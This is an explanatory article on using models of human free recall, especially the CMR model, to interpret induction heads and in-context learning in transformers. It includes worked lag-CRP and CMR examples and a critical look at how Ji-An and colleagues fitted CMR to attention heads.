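# Human memory models as hypotheses about in-context learning in transformers

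## How human recall is measured and how a transformer reads its context

Most of today's large language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer produces text one small piece at a time, and each prediction can draw on anything earlier in the prompt, such as a name from the first paragraph, the layout of a table or a phrase that has already occurred once. Finding the right earlier item is a retrieval problem. Psychologists have studied a similar problem in people for about a century, often by asking volunteers to recall lists of words, and have used the results to build mathematical models that predict which word a person is likely to recall next.

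Since about 2023, researchers have applied several of these models to transformers. A model built to explain human recall might tell them what to look for inside a transformer, because it specifies internal quantities and the rules by which they change. In a transformer, unlike in a brain, an experimenter can inspect every number and switch off any component. But recall curves have simple shapes, such as a peak or a slope, and two quite different systems can produce the same one, so similar curves may not show that transformers and people recall in the same way.

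### The free recall task

In free recall, an experimenter presents a list of words one at a time and then asks the participant to recall as many as possible, in any order. Serial recall uses the same kind of list but requires the original order. The psychologist B. B. Murdock published a widely used free recall experiment in 1962. In one condition, 15 people each heard 80 lists of 30 common words, at one word per second.

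The serial position curve plots the chance of recalling a word against its place in the list. *Associative retrieval processes in free recall* (Kahana, 1996) describes the curve's usual shape: a small rise for the first words (the primacy effect), a large rise for the last ones (the recency effect) and a mostly flat stretch between them. People also tend to begin recall with the last words. *A Retrieved Context Model of Serial Recall and Free Recall* attributes this to the mental cue available when the list ends, in which recent words weigh most.

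The curve doesn't show how one recalled word leads to the next, which for a long time seemed unimportant. In 1962 Asch and Ebenholtz reported that only 18% of successive recalls reproduced neighbouring list words in forward order, and concluded that the order of recall bore little relation to the order of study. Kahana sorted the transitions between recalled words by their distance in the study list and calculated how often people made a transition of each distance when it was possible.

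Lag is the number of list positions from the word just recalled to another word, positive for later words and negative for earlier ones. For example, a move from the fifth word to the ninth has a lag of +4, and a move from the ninth to the second has a lag of −7 (Lohnas and Healey, 2021, *The role of context in episodic memory*). The lag-CRP (conditional response probability as a function of lag) is the number of times participants made a move of a given lag divided by the number of times that lag was possible. Words the participant has already recalled no longer count as possible destinations, according to *Recall order*, part of the documentation for Psifr, a software package for free recall data.

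### A lag-CRP by hand

Suppose a participant studies a list of six words: lamp, river, coat, apple, ticket, wheel. The participant then recalls wheel, river, coat, ticket and apple, in that order, but forgets lamp. This recall contains four moves from one word to the next.

| Move | Lag made | Lags still possible |
|---|---|---|
| wheel (6) to river (2) | −4 | −5, −4, −3, −2, −1 |
| river (2) to coat (3) | +1 | −1, +1, +2, +3 |
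| coat (3) to ticket (5) | +2 | −2, +1, +2 |
| ticket (5) to apple (4) | −1 | −4, −1 |

After coat, for instance, a lag of −1 is excluded because it would lead back to river, which the participant has already recalled. Adding up the two right-hand columns for each lag gives the curve.

| Lag | −5 | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | +1 | +2 | +3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Times made | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
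| Times possible | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Lag-CRP | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

The participant moved forward one place once and back one place once, but the forward step was available only twice and the backward step three times. Dividing actual by available steps therefore gives a higher rate for the forward step (1/2) than for the backward step (1/3). The value of 0.50 at lag −4 is an artifact of using a single short sequence that started at the end of the list. Real curves average over many lists (more than 1,200 trials for each of Murdock's conditions), and analysts often discard the first three recalls of each trial, when people are still recalling items from the end of the list.

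Researchers don't all calculate the denominator in the same way. *Item-dependent cues in serial order are tracked by the magnitude*, a paper on serial recall, gives the example of the list ABCDEF recalled as ABDC, and counts a lag of −1 as possible after every item except A. Under the stricter rule, which excludes items already recalled, that lag was possible only after D, because A had been recalled before B. The choice matters most at short backward lags, where researchers look for asymmetry.

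Two features of the curve recur throughout the work on transformers. The contiguity effect is the peak at short lags, which means that after recalling one word, people tend to recall another they studied close to it in time. Forward asymmetry means that the curve is higher at positive lags than at negative ones. Kahana found that people were about twice as likely to go on to the word studied immediately after the one they had just recalled as to the word studied immediately before it.

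### What an attention head computes

A language model splits its input into tokens, each a word or a fragment of a word, and for every position in the text it assigns a probability to each possible next token. It first converts each token into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents the token's identity, and it also encodes the token's position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced a clear description of the steps that follow. Each position has its own residual stream, a running sum of the original embedding and everything the layers have added so far. A layer "reads" from the stream by multiplying it by a matrix of learned weights, and "writes" by adding its result back. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the model converts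 these scores into probabilities.

Two kinds of component do the adding. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) works on one position at a time, while an attention head moves information from one position to another. Without attention heads, a model can predict the next token only from the current one, as when "Obama" follows "Barack", no matter how much text came before. Explaining how a transformer retrieves something from its prompt therefore largely means explaining what its attention heads do.

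At each position, as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes the sequence, a head reads the streams of the current and all earlier positions, settles how much each of them counts, gathers information from them accordingly and writes the result into the current stream. Three learned matrices do the reading. Write $x_i$ for the residual stream at position $i$. The head computes a query, a key and a value:

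$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_j = W_K x_j, \qquad v_j = W_V x_j.$$

The query represents what the current position needs, the key represents what an earlier position offers for matching, and the value is the content that will move if the match succeeds. The attention score is the raw match between a query and a key, and the attention weight is the share of attention that the score becomes after a function called the softmax:

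$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}},$$

where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The weights at each position add up to one. The head then adds $W_O \sum_j a_{ij} v_j$ to the current stream, where $W_O$ is a fourth learned matrix.

An attention head's scores can look very different from its weights, which softmax computes from the scores. If three positions receive scores of 4, 1 and 0, softmax gives the first about 94% of the attention, the second about 5% and the third less than 2%. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (Ji-An, Benna and colleagues, 2024) plots scores in its graphs of heads with a broad peak around some position, similar to the pattern in human recall, so the weights may be much more concentrated than the graphs suggest. Neither scores nor weights are the probability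 that the model will output a given token, since the value and output matrices determine what an attended position contributes.

### How an induction head completes a pattern

An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token, attends to the token that followed it and raises that token's probability. For example, when a model has to predict the sixth token after A B C D A, an induction head raises the probability of B. The letters stand for arbitrary words, so nothing in the model's training makes one continuation more likely than another.

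The usual circuit needs two heads in different layers. The head in the earlier layer attends from each position to the one just before it and copies that token's identity forward. The residual stream at position 2 then encodes both the current token, B, and the token before it, A. The induction head is in a later layer. At position 5, it forms its query from the current token, A. Its keys come from the copied information about preceding tokens, so the query matches the key at position 2, and that position gets nearly all of the attention weight. The head then copies the identity of B from position 2 into the residual stream at position 5, which raises the logit for B.

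A single layer cannot do this, because before the first head acts, no position contains information about its neighbour's identity. Elhage and colleagues studied very small transformers with attention heads and no MLPs, and found induction heads only in models with at least two layers. The earlier head can supply information to the induction head's keys, as above (K-composition), or to its queries (Q-composition). In Q-composition, the earlier head retrieves the position where the current token occurred before, and the induction head attends to the position after that.

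*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines induction heads by their behaviour because wiring is hard to trace in large models. On a repeated sequence of random tokens, an induction head must attend to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current one (prefix matching), and its output must raise the logit of the token it attends to (copying).

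In free recall terms, the second A corresponds to the word just recalled, and the induction head moves by a lag of +1. A person with an equally strict lag-CRP would recite every list in order without skipping a word. Ji-An and colleagues apply this parallel by giving a model two copies of the same random list, the first as the study phase and the second as the recall phase. The analogy is loose because a human participant chooses each recalled word, which then affects the next choice, whereas the experimenter writes the whole second copy in advance. Tokens also stay available after they are repeated, so every lag within the list remains possible, including a lag of 0 (the repeated token itself), and there is no counterpart to the correction for availability that shaped the human curve.

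### Two meanings of in-context learning

Induction heads might explain in-context learning, which is a model's use of information in its prompt to improve its predictions without changing its weights. Researchers measure in-context learning in two ways, and results for one measure do not necessarily hold for the other.

One measure of in-context learning is how much a model's prediction error, or loss, falls as a text goes on. The loss at a token is large when the model gave that token a low probability. Later tokens are on average easier to predict because the model has more context to use. Olsson and colleagues compute a score by subtracting the average loss at the 50th token from the average loss at the 500th. If the loss is 3.0 at the 50th token and 2.6 at the 500th, the score is −0.4, and a more negative score means more in-context learning. They chose the two positions more or less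 arbitrarily and report that other choices lead to the same conclusions.

The other measure is few-shot learning, which OpenAI's 2020 GPT-3 paper made famous. The prompt contains several worked examples of a task, such as sums with answers or English words with French translations, followed by a new case for the model to solve.

Falling error over the context and few-shot learning go together on average, but a model could show one without the other. If a novel keeps mentioning the same unusual surname, a model can predict later text better just by copying it, but copying alone will not translate a word that appears nowhere in the prompt. Olsson and colleagues were referring to falling error when they proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning, and they accept that this measure does not isolate any specific behaviour. They rate their evidence as strong and causal for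 small attention-only models, but medium and correlational for large models. Whether the same heads explain few-shot learning is a separate empirical question.

### Four questions for a borrowed memory model

When someone proposes that a model of human recall describes a transformer, four questions help to establish how much the proposal has earned:

1. Do the curves match?
2. Do the equations match?
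3. Does disabling the proposed part remove the behaviour?
4. Does changing the variable the theory names produce the change it predicts, where a rival account predicts otherwise?

A circuit hypothesis is a claim that named components, connected in a stated way, produce a stated behaviour. It is verified only when the answers to questions 3 and 4 are both yes. Matching curves or equations can suggest a hypothesis, and a curve can be a useful measurement by itself, but neither kind of match rules out a different mechanism.

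Psychologists have already seen a flawed memory model fit the serial position curve well enough to give little reason for doubt. In the paper that introduced the lag-CRP, Kahana tested a then-leading theory, the search of associative memory (SAM) model, in which words that spend time together in a small short-term store become linked, and the links later guide recall. Fitted to Murdock's 30-word lists, SAM accounted reasonably well for the serial position curve, with a misfit (chi-square) of 169, and for the average order in which words were recalled, with a misfit of 122. On the conditional response probabilities, the misfit was 1,169. SAM's links are equally strong in both directions, so the model could not produce the forward asymmetry. Kahana reduced that misfit to 251 with several changes, one of which put the asymmetry in by hand by giving forward and backward links separate strengths.

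Equations constrain a theory more tightly than recall curves do, because they specify which quantity should be stored where. For example, Ji-An and colleagues rewrite CMR, an influential model of free recall, as two layers of attention. But an algebraic match only shows what a transformer could compute, and a trained transformer may produce the same output in another way. An induction head, which completes "A B ... A" with "B", can be wired in two ways, and only Q-composition corresponds to their version of CMR.

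The remaining approach is to intervene on the model through ablation, which means disabling a component to see what changes. Ablation needs a control because damage to almost any part of a network may do some harm. In *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) gave models a serial recall task with worked examples in the prompt. With no heads disabled, the probability that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct followed a recalled item with the next one on the list was 0.98. Disabling 50 heads that scored high on induction cut this to 0.28, while disabling 50 random heads left it at 0.90. A gap that large is good evidence that the heads matter for the task, but it doesn't show which of their properties matters. Ji-An and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in their own ablations. They chose which heads to remove by their resemblance to human recall, but those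 heads might contribute to in-context learning through some other characteristic. Ablation can also understate a head's importance, because other heads sometimes compensate for the loss.

This raises the fourth question, for which memory research again has a precedent. Lohnas and Healey list several mechanisms that could each produce a contiguity effect in people. One is a short-term store like SAM's, which links words that occupy it together. Another is temporal context, a slowly changing internal state that is stored with each word and later helps to cue it. Both predict a peak at short lags when words are presented in quick succession. If the words are spread out so that no two share the store, an account that relies on the store alone predicts a flat curve, whereas the context account predicts that the peak will survive. *RECAPP-XPR*, which describes a smartphone app for memory experiments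 over longer periods, notes that researchers have observed contiguity at long intervals as well as short ones. It also points out that rehearsal could explain the effect at long intervals, since people who expect a test may rehearse earlier words while later ones arrive. Its planned experiments therefore include lists that participants have no reason to memorise.

The same kind of test can distinguish the two wirings of an induction head. An experimenter can overwrite the part of the residual stream at B's position that encodes the preceding token, A. A head that matches on that information will no longer attend to B, but a head whose query carries the position of the earlier A still will.

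## A model of human recall rewritten as two layers of attention

The context maintenance and retrieval model (CMR) recalls a list in two steps that resemble Q-composition in an induction head. A recalled word brings back the context in which the person studied it, and this context then cues the neighbouring words. The two mechanisms are similar enough that Ji-An and colleagues could rearrange CMR's equations into two attention heads.

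### How context came to explain contiguity

The idea of a drifting mental context is much older than CMR, and psychologists first used it to explain recency. In models that go back to a 1955 proposal by W. K. Estes, context is a large set of elements that switch on and off at random. Studying a word links it to whichever elements are active. If the test comes soon after the list, many elements linked to the last words are still active, so those words are the easiest to recall. But these models can't explain contiguity. *A Distributed Representation of Temporal Context* (Howard and Kahana, 2001) points out that recalling a word doesn't change a randomly drifting context, so it can't make the word's neighbours easier to recall.

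A 1999 experiment by Howard and Kahana had made this gap hard to ignore. Sixteen seconds of arithmetic at the end of a list greatly reduced the recency effect, which suggests that the arithmetic cleared any short-term store. Yet when people did the same arithmetic between consecutive words, they still tended to move between neighbouring words when recalling the list, more often forwards than backwards. Howard and Kahana first modelled this by letting each recalled word reset the whole context to its state when that word was studied. They later called that solution superficial because the model didn't explain how the reset happened. It had also needed an extra parameter to make forward moves more likely.

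Their 2001 paper introduced the temporal context model (TCM), in which the words themselves move the context. Each word evokes a context from the person's past encounters with it, and the current context shifts a little towards that evoked context. The words on a random list evoke unrelated contexts, so the shifts during study look like random drift. When the list repeats a word or the person recalls it, the word also evokes the context of its first appearance on the list. TCM was meant to explain recency and contiguity over short and long delays, with forward asymmetry as a by-product.

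In the model, context changes only when an item arrives, so an empty pause should leave recency intact, and Howard and Kahana cite older experiments in which it did. Temporal context therefore depends on how many items have arrived rather than how much time has passed, much as a token's position in a text depends on how many tokens precede it. This makes the model convenient to compare with transformers.

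TCM deals only with time. People also tend to recall words together if they have similar meanings or were studied in similar circumstances, for example while performing the same task on them. *A Context Maintenance and Retrieval Model of Organizational Processes in Free Recall* (Polyn, Norman and Kahana, 2009) generalised TCM into a model called CMR, which covers all three kinds of clustering. In CMR, clustering by meaning comes from long-standing links between context and words, and clustering by time and circumstance comes from links formed during the experiment. Gunn and Polyn note in *Bridging CRU and CMR in Free and Serial Recall* that the original TCM had no long-standing links from context to words. The comparison with attention heads uses only the temporal part of CMR, which is largely the same as TCM.

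### The equations of CMR

CMR represents each word by a vector $f_i$, a list of numbers with a one in the word's own slot and zeros elsewhere. The context after the $i$-th word is another vector, $t_i$:

$$t_i = \rho\, t_{i-1} + \beta\, t_i^{\mathrm{IN}}.$$

The input $t_i^{\mathrm{IN}}$ is the context that the current word evokes. The parameter β, between 0 and 1, sets how far each word moves the context, and ρ shrinks the old context so that the new one always has length one. If the input is orthogonal to the old context, $\rho = \sqrt{1-\beta^2}$.

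During study, a word can evoke only the context it had before the experiment. In the simplest version, this is the word's own vector, so $t_i^{\mathrm{IN}} = f_i$. The context is then a fading record of the list so far, in which the latest word has weight β, the one before it ρβ, the one before that ρ²β, and so on.

Two matrices store the associations that form during study. One leads from words to contexts and the other from contexts to words:

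$$M^{FT} = \sum_i t_{i-1} f_i^{\top}, \qquad M^{TF} = \sum_i f_i\, t_{i-1}^{\top}.$$

Both pair each word with $t_{i-1}$, the context just before the word arrived. When a person recalls the word from position $j$, the word evokes a mixture of its old context and the one it had on the list:

$$t^{\mathrm{IN}} = (1-\gamma)\, f_j + \gamma\, t_{j-1}.$$

The mixing parameter γ runs from 0 (only the context from before the experiment) to 1 (only the context from the list). In the 2001 paper, γ is the ratio of pre-experiment context to list context, so a higher value there means more pre-experiment context. The evoked mixture updates the current context by the first equation. The second matrix then gives each word on the list support equal to the overlap (inner product) between the current context and the context stored with that word. A final rule converts support into probabilities of recall.

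### Five words and one cue

Ji-An and colleagues explain the model with a list of five distinct words, plus a sixth slot for the context that exists before the list starts. With β = 0.7, ρ is about 0.714, and CMR stores these contexts:

| Word | Context stored with it | Start | Word 1 | Word 2 | Word 3 | Word 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $t_0$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | $t_1$ | 0.714 | 0.700 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
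| 3 | $t_2$ | 0.510 | 0.500 | 0.700 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | $t_3$ | 0.364 | 0.357 | 0.500 | 0.700 | 0 |
| 5 | $t_4$ | 0.260 | 0.255 | 0.357 | 0.500 | 0.700 |

Suppose that the person has just recalled word 3, and that the context it evokes is the only cue.

With γ = 0, word 3 evokes only its own vector, so the support for each word is its entry in the "Word 3" column, which is 0.700 for word 4, 0.500 for word 5 and 0 for words 1 and 2. Word 3 entered the context when it appeared on the list, so it is part of every later context and no earlier one. This produces the forward asymmetry in CMR without a separate parameter for stronger forward links.

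With γ = 1, word 3 evokes $t_2$, the third row of the table. Its overlap is 0.714 with the contexts one step away in either direction and 0.510 with those two steps away. For word 2, for example, the overlap is 0.714 × 0.510 + 0.700 × 0.500 = 0.714. Each step of drift multiplies the overlap by ρ in either direction, so support falls off evenly on both sides of word 3, which produces contiguity but no asymmetry.

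Values of γ in between give a mixture of the two:

| γ | Word 1 (lag −2) | Word 2 (lag −1) | Word 3 (lag 0) | Word 4 (lag +1) | Word 5 (lag +2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.700 | 0.500 |
| 0.5 | 0.255 | 0.357 | 0.500 | 0.707 | 0.505 |
| 1 | 0.510 | 0.714 | 1 | 0.714 | 0.510 |

The row for γ = 0.5 has the shape of a human lag-CRP, with a peak at short lags and a higher forward side. Howard and Kahana convert support to probability with a softmax, in which each word's chance of recall is proportional to $e^{2a/\tau}$, where $a$ is the word's support and τ is a sensitivity parameter. With τ = 1 and word 3 excluded, word 4 has a 39% chance of coming next and word 2 has 19%, which is close to the two-to-one preference for forward steps that Kahana found in people. With τ = 0.4 and the same γ, the preference is almost six to one. Because γ and τ can both change the asymmetry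 of the curve, we can't infer how much of the studied context a word brings back from the size of the asymmetry alone.

*A Retrieved Context Model of Serial Recall and Free Recall* reports fits to 30 people who did both tasks. On average, β was 0.58 during study and 0.79 during recall, and γ was 0.30 in free recall. In serial recall, where backward moves are errors, γ averaged 0.26, which was not a statistically significant difference. But participants whose γ fell more from free to serial recall also tended to reduce their steps to the preceding word more (a correlation of 0.81), as the theory predicts.

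Backward moves can be useful. In *Optimal policies for free recall*, Zhang, Griffiths and Norman (2022) calculated which settings of CMR would recall the most words. The best policy is to start with the first word and go forwards. A person who starts at the end does better by relying on the studied context, which can lead back through the list.

The example leaves out the context that was already present when the person recalled word 3. Suppose word 3 is the first word the person recalls after the list ends, and γ = 0. The old context still contains all five words, most strongly the last. After the update, words 4 and 5 have support of 0.75 and 0.71, and words 1 and 2 now have 0.09 and 0.13. So even with γ = 0, the full model sometimes recalls an earlier word next. Ji-An and colleagues use β = 0.7 and γ = 0 in their illustration of human-like recall.

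### From memory matrix to attention head

The step from CMR to attention depends on how the two matrices store their associations. Each is a sum of outer products. An outer product such as $t_2 f_3^{\top}$ is a table of numbers that pairs one vector with another. Multiplying it by the vector for word 3 returns $t_2$, and multiplying it by the vector for any other word returns zero. When the current word $f_k$ multiplies the whole sum, the terms can therefore be regrouped:

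$$M^{FT} f_k = \Big(\sum_i t_{i-1} f_i^{\top}\Big) f_k = \sum_i (f_i \cdot f_k)\, t_{i-1}.$$

The right-hand side compares the current word with every studied word, multiplies each result by the context stored with that word, and adds up the products. An attention head does the same, with the current word as the query, the studied words as the keys and their contexts as the values. The only difference is that there is no softmax, which makes this linear attention. The head is also causal (it draws only on earlier positions) because the matrix contains only words that have already appeared.

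The same regrouping works for the second matrix:

$$M^{TF} t_k = \sum_i (t_{i-1} \cdot t_k)\, f_i.$$

In the second layer, the query is the updated context, the keys are the stored contexts and the values are the words. The first head's output is part of this query, which is what defines Q-composition.

CMR learns a list by changing the strengths of its associations, whereas a transformer's weights stay fixed while it reads a prompt. The regrouping also removes this apparent conflict, because in the attention form, learning a word only makes one more key and one more value available to later positions.

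Ji-An and colleagues match the rest of the model piece by piece:

| In CMR | In a transformer |
|---|---|
| Word vector $f_i$ | Token embedding |
| Context $t_{i-1}$ | Position embedding |
| Word-to-context matrix $M^{FT}$ | Duplicate-token head in the first layer, which attends to earlier occurrences of the current token |
| Context a word had before the experiment | Output of an MLP |
| Context update | Addition to the residual stream |
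| Context-to-word matrix $M^{TF}$ | Induction head in the second layer |
| Comparison of the result with each word vector | Final matrix that produces the logits |

When word 3 of the five-word list appears a second time, the first head matches it to its earlier occurrence and returns $t_2$, the context stored with it. This is not yet a good cue for word 4, whose key is $t_3$. $t_2$ is the key for word 3 itself, which is why lag 0 has a support of 1 in the last row of the table of support.

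The query has to move one step forward. In a standard Q-composition head, the learned query and key matrices do this by matching each position with the one after it. CMR does it by combining the retrieved position with the word's own vector. During study, $t_3$ was 0.714 × $t_2$ plus 0.7 × $f_3$. At recall, word 3 evokes a mixture of $t_2$ and $f_3$. With γ at about 0.505, the proportions are the same as during study, so the evoked context points in exactly the direction of $t_3$, the next position.

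This forward step depends on which context is stored with each word, and that changed between two versions of the derivation. Ji-An Li, the 2024 paper's first author, sketched the earlier version at a research hackathon, in *Relating induction heads in Transformers to temporal context model in human free recall* (2023). It starts from TCM, which stores each word with the context just after the word has changed it ($t_3$ for word 3). The best match for a repeated word is then always its own earlier occurrence. This is not a problem in a model of people, who rarely recall the same word twice, but an induction head has to attend most to the word after that occurrence. The 2024 version stores each word with the preceding context, as Zhang and colleagues do, so its peak can fall at lag +1.

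CMR behaves exactly like an ideal induction head when β = 1 and γ = 0, because the context then contains only the latest word. The key for word 4 is word 3, so recalling word 3 gives full support to word 4 and none to any other word. Ji-An and colleagues call this setting sequential chaining, and it reproduces the list in order without skipping a word. Lower values of β spread some support to words further along.

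CMR matches Q-composition less well when γ is 0, because the contexts in $M^{FT}$ then play no part in recall and the duplicate-token head has no effect. The query is the current word's identity (plus whatever remains of the old context), and the keys are records of preceding words. This is closer to K-composition, in which the key also carries the identity of the preceding token. CMR can still produce a human-like recall curve in this setting, so finding such a curve in a trained head is weak evidence about which type of composition produced it, even if the head does behave like CMR.

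### What the rewriting leaves out

The regrouping of each matrix is ordinary algebra and holds exactly. It shows that CMR, a leading model of human recall, and a two-layer attention circuit can carry out nearly the same computation, and it specifies what each head would have to match and move. This is a strong answer to the second of the four questions about a borrowed memory model, whether the equations match. The two still differ in the softmax, in how the context is produced, and in the parts of CMR that the rewriting drops.

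The lack of a softmax inside the heads affects how sharply they select. In the row for γ = 0.5, word 4 has about 30% of the total support, counting word 3 itself, and a linear head would mix the five words in those proportions. A softmax head that first multiplied the same scores by 20 would give word 4 about 97% of its attention. It would rank the words in the same order but return nearly a pure copy of word 4. When CMR uses a softmax, it does so only at the end, to choose a word, which corresponds to a transformer's output layer.

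Linear and softmax heads also treat repeated words differently. If a word has appeared ten times, a linear head adds up the ten contexts, whereas a softmax head takes a weighted average of them. TCM keeps the sum from growing too large by weakening a word's old associations whenever it stores a new one, and Li's version matches linear attention exactly only if this weakening is switched off. The difference doesn't arise in a list of distinct words, but it does in ordinary text, which repeats many words.

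The second gap is that CMR computes its contexts in sequence, each from the one before, while a transformer processes all the positions in a prompt in parallel within each layer. A standard position embedding also doesn't depend on the text, whereas CMR's context for word 4 consists largely of words 1 to 3. Treating the two as equivalent assumes that CMR's contexts are already available when the first head acts, and the count of two layers depends on that assumption.

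The gap may not be very wide. During the study of distinct words, each context is a weighted sum of earlier word vectors, with weights that shrink by a constant factor per step. An attention head that favours recent positions could compute this sum for every position at once, up to an overall scale factor. Tracking the context through recall would take more heads, because each retrieved context also feeds into later ones. Ji-An and colleagues suggest that deeper transformers might build something similar in the residual stream, but they do not test this.

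The type of language model that transformers replaced doesn't have this gap. *Sequence-to-Sequence Models with Attention Mechanistically Map to the Architecture of Human Memory* (2025) compares CMR with early neural translation systems. These systems combined attention with a recurrent network, which updates an internal state word by word, and that state can serve directly as temporal context. Used as a model of human recall, such a system accounted for people's average and best performance as well as context-based memory models did.

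The rewriting also leaves out parts of a working CMR. *A Retrieved Context Model of Serial Recall and Free Recall* includes links between words of similar meaning, a rule for when to stop and a ban on recalling the same word twice. It also gives extra strength to early words, without which the model would show hardly any primacy effect. At the average values in its fits, the first word's link from context is 3.5 times as strong as it would otherwise be, and the second word's is about 1.8 times as strong. This extra strength would be easy to add to an attention head as a larger value vector for early words, but the stopping rule and the ban on repeats have no obvious place in either head.

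Whether training produces this circuit or the K-composition alternative is a separate question. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) describes induction in a small trained transformer whose first layer attends to the previous token, as K-composition requires. Li tried to determine which wiring the induction heads of GPT-2 small use, but could not distinguish between the two. Ji-An and colleagues also say it is unclear whether CMR describes the mechanism inside larger transformers. Their experiments on trained models compare CMR's predictions with the heads' attention scores rather than testing the mechanism itself.

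## Fitting the recall model to attention heads in trained language models

To find out whether trained models behave like CMR, Ji-An and colleagues measured how individual attention heads respond to a repeated list of words, then fitted CMR to each head's response. They used twelve models: GPT-2 small, eight sizes of Pythia (a family of research models with saved copies from many stages of training), Qwen-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B.

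### From a repeated list to a lag curve

The prompt is the repeated list described earlier, in which the first copy stands for study and the second for recall. The list has 100 common English words in random order, each a single token, and a marker token comes before it.

For each head, Ji-An and colleagues averaged the attention scores between the two copies by lag:

$$\bar{s}_\ell = \frac{1}{N-2|\ell|}\sum_{p=|\ell|+1}^{N-|\ell|} s_{p+N,\;p+\ell}$$

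Here $N$ is 100, $\ell$ is the lag, $s$ is an attention score, and position 1 is the first word. At lag +1, each repeated word contributes its attention score for the word that followed it in the first copy. Words too near either end of the list are excluded, leaving 98 words at lag +1 and 90 at lag +5.

The method reduces each head to eleven scores, one for each lag from −5 to +5. The score at lag 0 has no counterpart in human lag-CRPs.

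The strongest induction head in GPT-2 small is L5H1 (layer 5, head 1, counting from zero). Ji-An and colleagues gave it a matching score of 0.96, where 1 means all the attention counted goes to the token an ideal induction head would choose. Its copying score was 0.53, on a scale from −1 to 1 where positive values mean a head tends to raise the logit of the token it attends to. Its lag curve has the two main features of human recall. The curve is higher within two positions of the earlier occurrence than four or more positions away, and higher at positive lags than at negative ones.

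### CMR distance

To put a number on the resemblance, Ji-An and colleagues defined CMR distance, the error that remains when CMR fits a head's lag curve as well as it can:

$$d_{\mathrm{CMR}} = \min_{q}\;\frac{1}{11}\sum_{\ell=-5}^{5}\frac{(q_\ell-\bar{s}_\ell)^2}{\mathrm{Var}(\bar{s}_\ell)}$$

The curve $q$ must be one that CMR can produce. The search covers 20 values of β for the study phase, 21 values of β for recall and 11 values of γ, or 4,620 combinations. A further parameter sets the scale. Dividing by a variance makes heads with large and small scores comparable.

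In GPT-2 small, the distances fell into two rough groups, one with a peak near 0.1 and a more scattered one around 2.4. Ji-An and colleagues called a head CMR-like if its distance was below 0.5. They based this cutoff partly on the two groups and partly on judging the curves by eye, since many heads with distances of 0.6 to 0.8 had curves unlike human ones. A stricter cutoff of 0.1 gave the same overall results.

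CMR-like heads were most common in the middle and late layers. In the first version of the paper, from May 2024, they were mostly 50% to 80% of the way through Pythia models with fewer than a billion parameters, and more spread out in larger ones. Heads with a high matching score and a positive copying score tended to have low distances, so the distance measure largely identifies heads that researchers already knew as induction heads.

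In Pythia, both values of β rose over the first ten training checkpoints analysed, while the model's loss on the repeated list fell sharply. At the end of training, β was higher for recall than for study, and both values were similar to those fitted to human data, which the first version of the paper gives as 0.5 to 0.8. Qwen-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B gave similar values. The people in the serial and free recall experiment described earlier also had a higher β for recall than for study.

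Ji-An and colleagues suggest that a β below 1 could help a model for the same reason it may help people. If the next word is poorly encoded, a context that also points to later words allows recall to continue. They did not test this, for example by corrupting the next word and checking whether heads with a lower β perform better. We would also expect a high β from any head that attends mostly to the next word.

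### A baseline that may not have been fitted

A low CMR distance is more meaningful if a simpler curve fits worse. Ji-An and colleagues therefore also fitted a Gaussian (a bell curve) with four free parameters, the same number as CMR: height, centre, width and baseline. They averaged the CMR and Gaussian distances over the strongest induction heads from all twelve models.

| Induction heads | CMR distance | Gaussian distance |
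|---|---|---|
| Top 20 | 0.11 | 1.0 |
| Top 50 | 0.05 | 0.98 |
| Top 100 | 0.12 | 0.98 |
| Top 200 | 0.12 | 0.97 |

The paper concludes that CMR describes these heads significantly better (p < 0.0001). But the Gaussian distances are suspiciously close to 1. The printed formula does not specify what the variance is taken over. If it is taken across the eleven lags, a flat line at the head's average score has a distance of 1, because its squared error is the variance. A Gaussian can produce that flat line by setting its height to zero, so its best fit can never score above 1, and an average of 0.98 would mean that the bell curves explained almost none of the variation across lags.

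That would be odd for induction heads, whose curves have a clear peak. A narrow Gaussian can reproduce a single spike at lag +1 almost perfectly, and a wider one can closely follow a typical CMR curve. For example, a Gaussian with centre 0.9, width 1.8, height 0.52 and baseline 0.12 has a distance of about 0.05 from the CMR curve in the five-word example (β = 0.7, γ = 0.5) when that curve is extended to eleven lags. A computer search could improve on these hand-picked values. If CMR fits a head well with a curve like this one, a Gaussian should also score far below 1.

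On this reading, the fitting procedure most likely got stuck near a flat line. The very small p-value would not rule this out, because it shows only that the gap is consistent from head to head. Alternatively, the variance may measure how much the scores at each lag differ from word to word. A flat line would then have no fixed distance, and the values near 1 would be a coincidence. The formula alone doesn't show which reading is right, so the comparison is weak evidence that CMR beats a simple bump.

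If the top 50 heads include the top 20, as the labels suggest, the CMR averages also imply that heads 21 to 50 have an average distance of at most 0.02, while the next 50 average almost 0.2. Such a jump is possible but surprising, and the paper doesn't comment on it.

### What else fits the recall model

CMR fits eleven points with four adjustable parameters, which is not extreme, and the Gaussian also has four. The larger problem is that CMR can produce the curves of heads with quite different functions.

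When β is 1 for both study and recall, each context contains only the latest word. CMR then behaves like an ideal induction head if γ = 0. If γ = 1, a repeated word brings back the context stored with it, which matches only that word's earlier occurrence. All the support then falls on lag 0, as in an ideal duplicate-token head. The grid includes both settings, so two heads that attend to different words can both have a CMR distance of zero.

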